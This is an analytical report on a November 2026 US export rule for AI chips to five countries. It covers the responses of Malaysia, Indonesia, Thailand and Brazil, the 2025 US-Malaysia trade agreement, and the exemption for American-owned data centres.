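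Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand stopped in late November. Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers told clients there that Nvidia was not allowing them to ship server orders, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in ANTARA's *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). Nobody has said whether the halt is temporary. It is harsher than the US rule, which at least lets a Malaysian buyer apply for a licence. A data centre that disclosed every tenant to BIS and received a licence could still have to wait for Nvidia to release the servers.

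### Anwar's line on American and other investors

Prime Minister Anwar told Parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a US condition on chips that American companies produce in Malaysia. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he said these chips "cannot be exported to other countries except the US", but that Malaysia would "not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold", such as any that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and producing chips for their own markets. He had told President Trump the same at a recent meeting in Manila.

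Prime Minister Anwar was answering concerns about the November rule, but these remarks were about who may buy the chips that American companies have long packaged and tested in Malaysia, especially in Penang, and shipped abroad. The November rule concerns AI chips, most of them made in Taiwan, that enter Malaysia and stay there in data centres. It does not require anyone to send Malaysian-made chips to the United States, and it does not forbid a Chinese company to build a chip factory in Malaysia.

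| | Anwar's remarks of 1 December | The US rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips | Those that companies make in Malaysia | AI chips that companies bring into Malaysia |
| What matters | The nationality of the manufacturer and the destination of its exports | The ownership of the data centre, and the headquarters or parent of those who use its computing power |
| What companies would have to disclose | Nothing that Anwar mentioned | Where the recipient has its headquarters and, for some deliveries, how much Chinese customers use |

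The Straits Times headline that Malaysia "agrees" to the US rule for American firms is therefore misleading. Anwar did not say whether Malaysia accepts that BIS may license deliveries to Malaysian companies, or whether data centres should tell their suppliers about Chinese tenants.

Prime Minister Anwar compared the American condition to a Saudi investor producing oil in Malaysia and wanting it processed in Saudi Arabia. If China imposed similar conditions on its own companies, he said, that would be up to the companies. On this view, an investor and its home government may decide what happens to the investor's products. This reasoning can be extended to data centres, but it settles little there. A Malaysian company that buys its own H100s is not an American investor, yet the United States still claims a say over who uses them. Anwar's principle gives Malaysia grounds to object to that claim,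 but he did not do so.

### The trade agreement of October 2025

When Anwar spoke of "existing agreements", he was probably referring to the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which he and President Trump signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The United States kept its general tariff on Malaysian goods at 19 per cent and exempted a long list of products. Malaysia promised to lower many of its trade barriers and to cooperate on economic security.

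The article on export controls commits Malaysia to cooperate with the United States in regulating trade in sensitive technology, and to keep Malaysian companies from undermining American controls, for instance by selling a buyer items that American companies may not sell to that buyer. This undertaking between governments does not by itself oblige a data centre in Johor to name a tenant, because Malaysian courts apply treaties only through domestic legislation.

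Most of the argument in Malaysia was about a different article. Under it, if the United States restricts imports from a third country for reasons of economic or national security, it can notify Malaysia, which must then adopt a measure with an equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for doing so. Opposition politicians and the former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad accused Anwar of giving up the country's sovereignty. They feared that Malaysia would have to join American trade measures against China, its largest trading partner.

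Malaysia's government answered that the duty arises only when both countries share the concern, and that it would act under its own laws. The wording does refer to a shared concern, so this reading is reasonable, but it leaves open what happens if Washington insists that the concern is shared and Malaysia disagrees. Malaysia would not easily win that argument, because it sells so much to the United States.

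For AI chips, the critics would do better to cite the article on export controls. The article about third countries covers imports into the United States, so it gives the US government no right to demand that Malaysia copy the remote-access rule. The export-control article commits Malaysia not to undermine American export controls. BIS can change those controls overnight without consulting Malaysia, as it did in November 2026, so Malaysia's commitment grows whenever BIS expands them.

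The signed agreement was to enter into force 60 days after the two governments had notified each other that they had completed their domestic procedures. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind President Trump's tariffs did not authorise them, which removed much of what Malaysia had been bargaining over. Anwar's statement of 1 December leaves the agreement's status unclear, since it refers both to existing agreements and to ongoing negotiations.

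Malaysia has gained little on AI chips from its promises. By November 2026 it had required exit permits for more than a year and had signed an agreement to cooperate on export controls, but BIS still put it on the list of five countries with a higher risk of diversion. US officials may argue that the permits had not stopped the smuggling, but they have not published the figures for Malaysia needed to judge this.

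### Are American-owned data centres safer?

The November rule exempts American-owned data centres in the five countries from a licence that locally owned ones need. An unnamed source in the Thai technology industry, interviewed for The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026), expected this to help Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Customers who want the latest chips without delay may move to these companies. Thai operators would pay for longer procurement and more staff to check customers, and might have to leave some capacity unused.

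BIS has a reasonable case for treating the two groups differently, because US authorities can investigate and punish an American parent company at home. A large American cloud company also has far more to lose from a violation than a new company in Johor with one building. American officials have not accused Amazon, Microsoft or Google of diverting chips in any of the smuggling prosecutions they have publicised.

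But the exclusion also covers other companies, because it depends on where the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The smuggling cases show that this is a poor guide to honesty. ALX Solutions was a Californian company, and some of the declared customers in Operation Gatekeeper were in the United States. A smuggler who can set up a front company in Southeast Asia can probably set one up in Delaware too, and might then receive chips in Johor with only a report, while an honest Malaysian company would need a licence.

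The difference is also hard to defend as a way to learn about end clients. A Malaysian company that applies for a licence may have to describe its business to BIS, while an American company does not need to apply. Both must count their Chinese customers to see whether they exceed the remote-access threshold. If Chinese companies rent 700 H100s from each, BIS may learn more about the Malaysian company's customers than about the American company's.

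BIS could have let local companies earn the same treatment. The approval programme of October 2024 was open to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia on published but demanding conditions. The temporary exemption that BIS gave the Emirati company G42 in July 2026 shows that foreign ownership need not prevent BIS from trusting a company. Without a similar option, a Malaysian operator cannot shorten its wait by being careful.

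The objection is therefore a valid complaint about unequal treatment of companies, even if the strongest American cloud companies deserve some of the confidence that BIS places in them. Governments in the region have not pressed it hard. A Malaysian minister who opposed the exclusion would be attacking an advantage for the country's biggest investors. The United States was the largest foreign investor in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion each from China and Singapore.

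### Indonesia

CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026) reported on 19 November that Indonesia's government said it was reviewing the rule's potential effects. Eight days later Meutya Hafid, the minister for communication and digital affairs, announced that ministries would agree on a single national position and that the government would continue to enforce its rules against the misuse of digital infrastructure. The government would also ask American officials to clarify how they will apply the rule, so that Indonesian companies that comply can keep buying chips.

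The second measure came with a request to data centres. "We urge data center operators to know who their customers are", Hafid said, and what they use the computing power for. The ministry calls these principles "Know Your Customer" and "Know Your Customer's Workload". They go further in substance than Malaysia's proposed law, which so far concerns operators, sites and chips. But Hafid only urged companies to follow them, and announced no penalty, deadline or duty to pass the information to the government.

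Knowing the workload is harder. A cloud company will usually have to ask the customer what it is running, then compare the answer with what the company can measure. A chatbot for Indonesian users, for example, should use more power in the daytime than at four in the morning.

Hafid also played down the effects, saying that most AI services the public uses, including systems that recommend content or products, fall outside the rule. But the exception for recommendation systems is part of the controls on Chinese customers. An Indonesian online shop that wanted to install its own H100s would apparently still need its supplier to obtain a licence, because Indonesia is one of the five countries.

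Jacob Helberg of the US State Department gave a friendly but general reply. ANTARA's *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) reports that he told journalists on 1 December that only trusted partners would keep access to American technology, and that Washington looked forward to working with Singapore, Indonesia and others in the region. Helberg did not say what a country has to do to become trusted, although Malaysia and Indonesia had both asked for official details of the rule.

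### Thailand

Thai officials were the least worried. Narit Therdsteerasukdi, head of the Board of Investment, which grants incentives to investors, said on 18 November that the rule was unlikely to affect Thailand. กรุงเทพธุรกิจ's *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026) gives three reasons for this view. Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia face the same terms, so the rule does not put Thailand at a disadvantage to its regional rivals. The board approves only sound projects, for which extra reporting is no obstacle. The main digital investors in Thailand are American companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

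Narit even welcomed the extra reporting because he thought it would make the industry more transparent and credible. No other official in the five countries is known to have praised the disclosure itself. The argument about rivals is weaker than it sounds, because Vietnam, the Philippines and India also want data centres and are not on the list. Narit is right about American investors, but in saying so he concedes what the industry source complained of. The rule spares Thailand largely because Americans own so much of its digital industry.

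Other Thai authorities were also calm. The central bank expected only a limited effect on data centres, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026). The commerce ministry began a review and pointed out that few of Thailand's chip imports, apparently 0.7 per cent, come from the United States. That figure is a poor measure of Thailand's exposure to the rule, because the rule also covers Nvidia chips that reach Thailand from Taiwan or inside servers from other countries.

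### Brazil

Brazil is the only one of the five countries outside Southeast Asia, and the only one in Latin America, as Lucas (2026) notes in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*. By 17 November, President Lula's government was assessing the rule's effects, according to *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026). No fuller official response is publicly known.

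The rule may affect the Brazilian state as a buyer. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, points to the federal government's plan to buy a supercomputer, and to the private data centres it encourages through a programme called Redata. Queiroz stresses that Washington can still approve sales case by case, so the rule is not an embargo.

If the supercomputer uses American AI chips above the controlled level, its supplier will need a licence, and BIS can ask what the machine is for. Brazilian ministries would have to explain their computing to a foreign agency or buy a machine with other chips. For a private data centre, such questions mostly add cost and delay, but a government that has to answer them about its own research has a stronger case that they affect its sovereignty.
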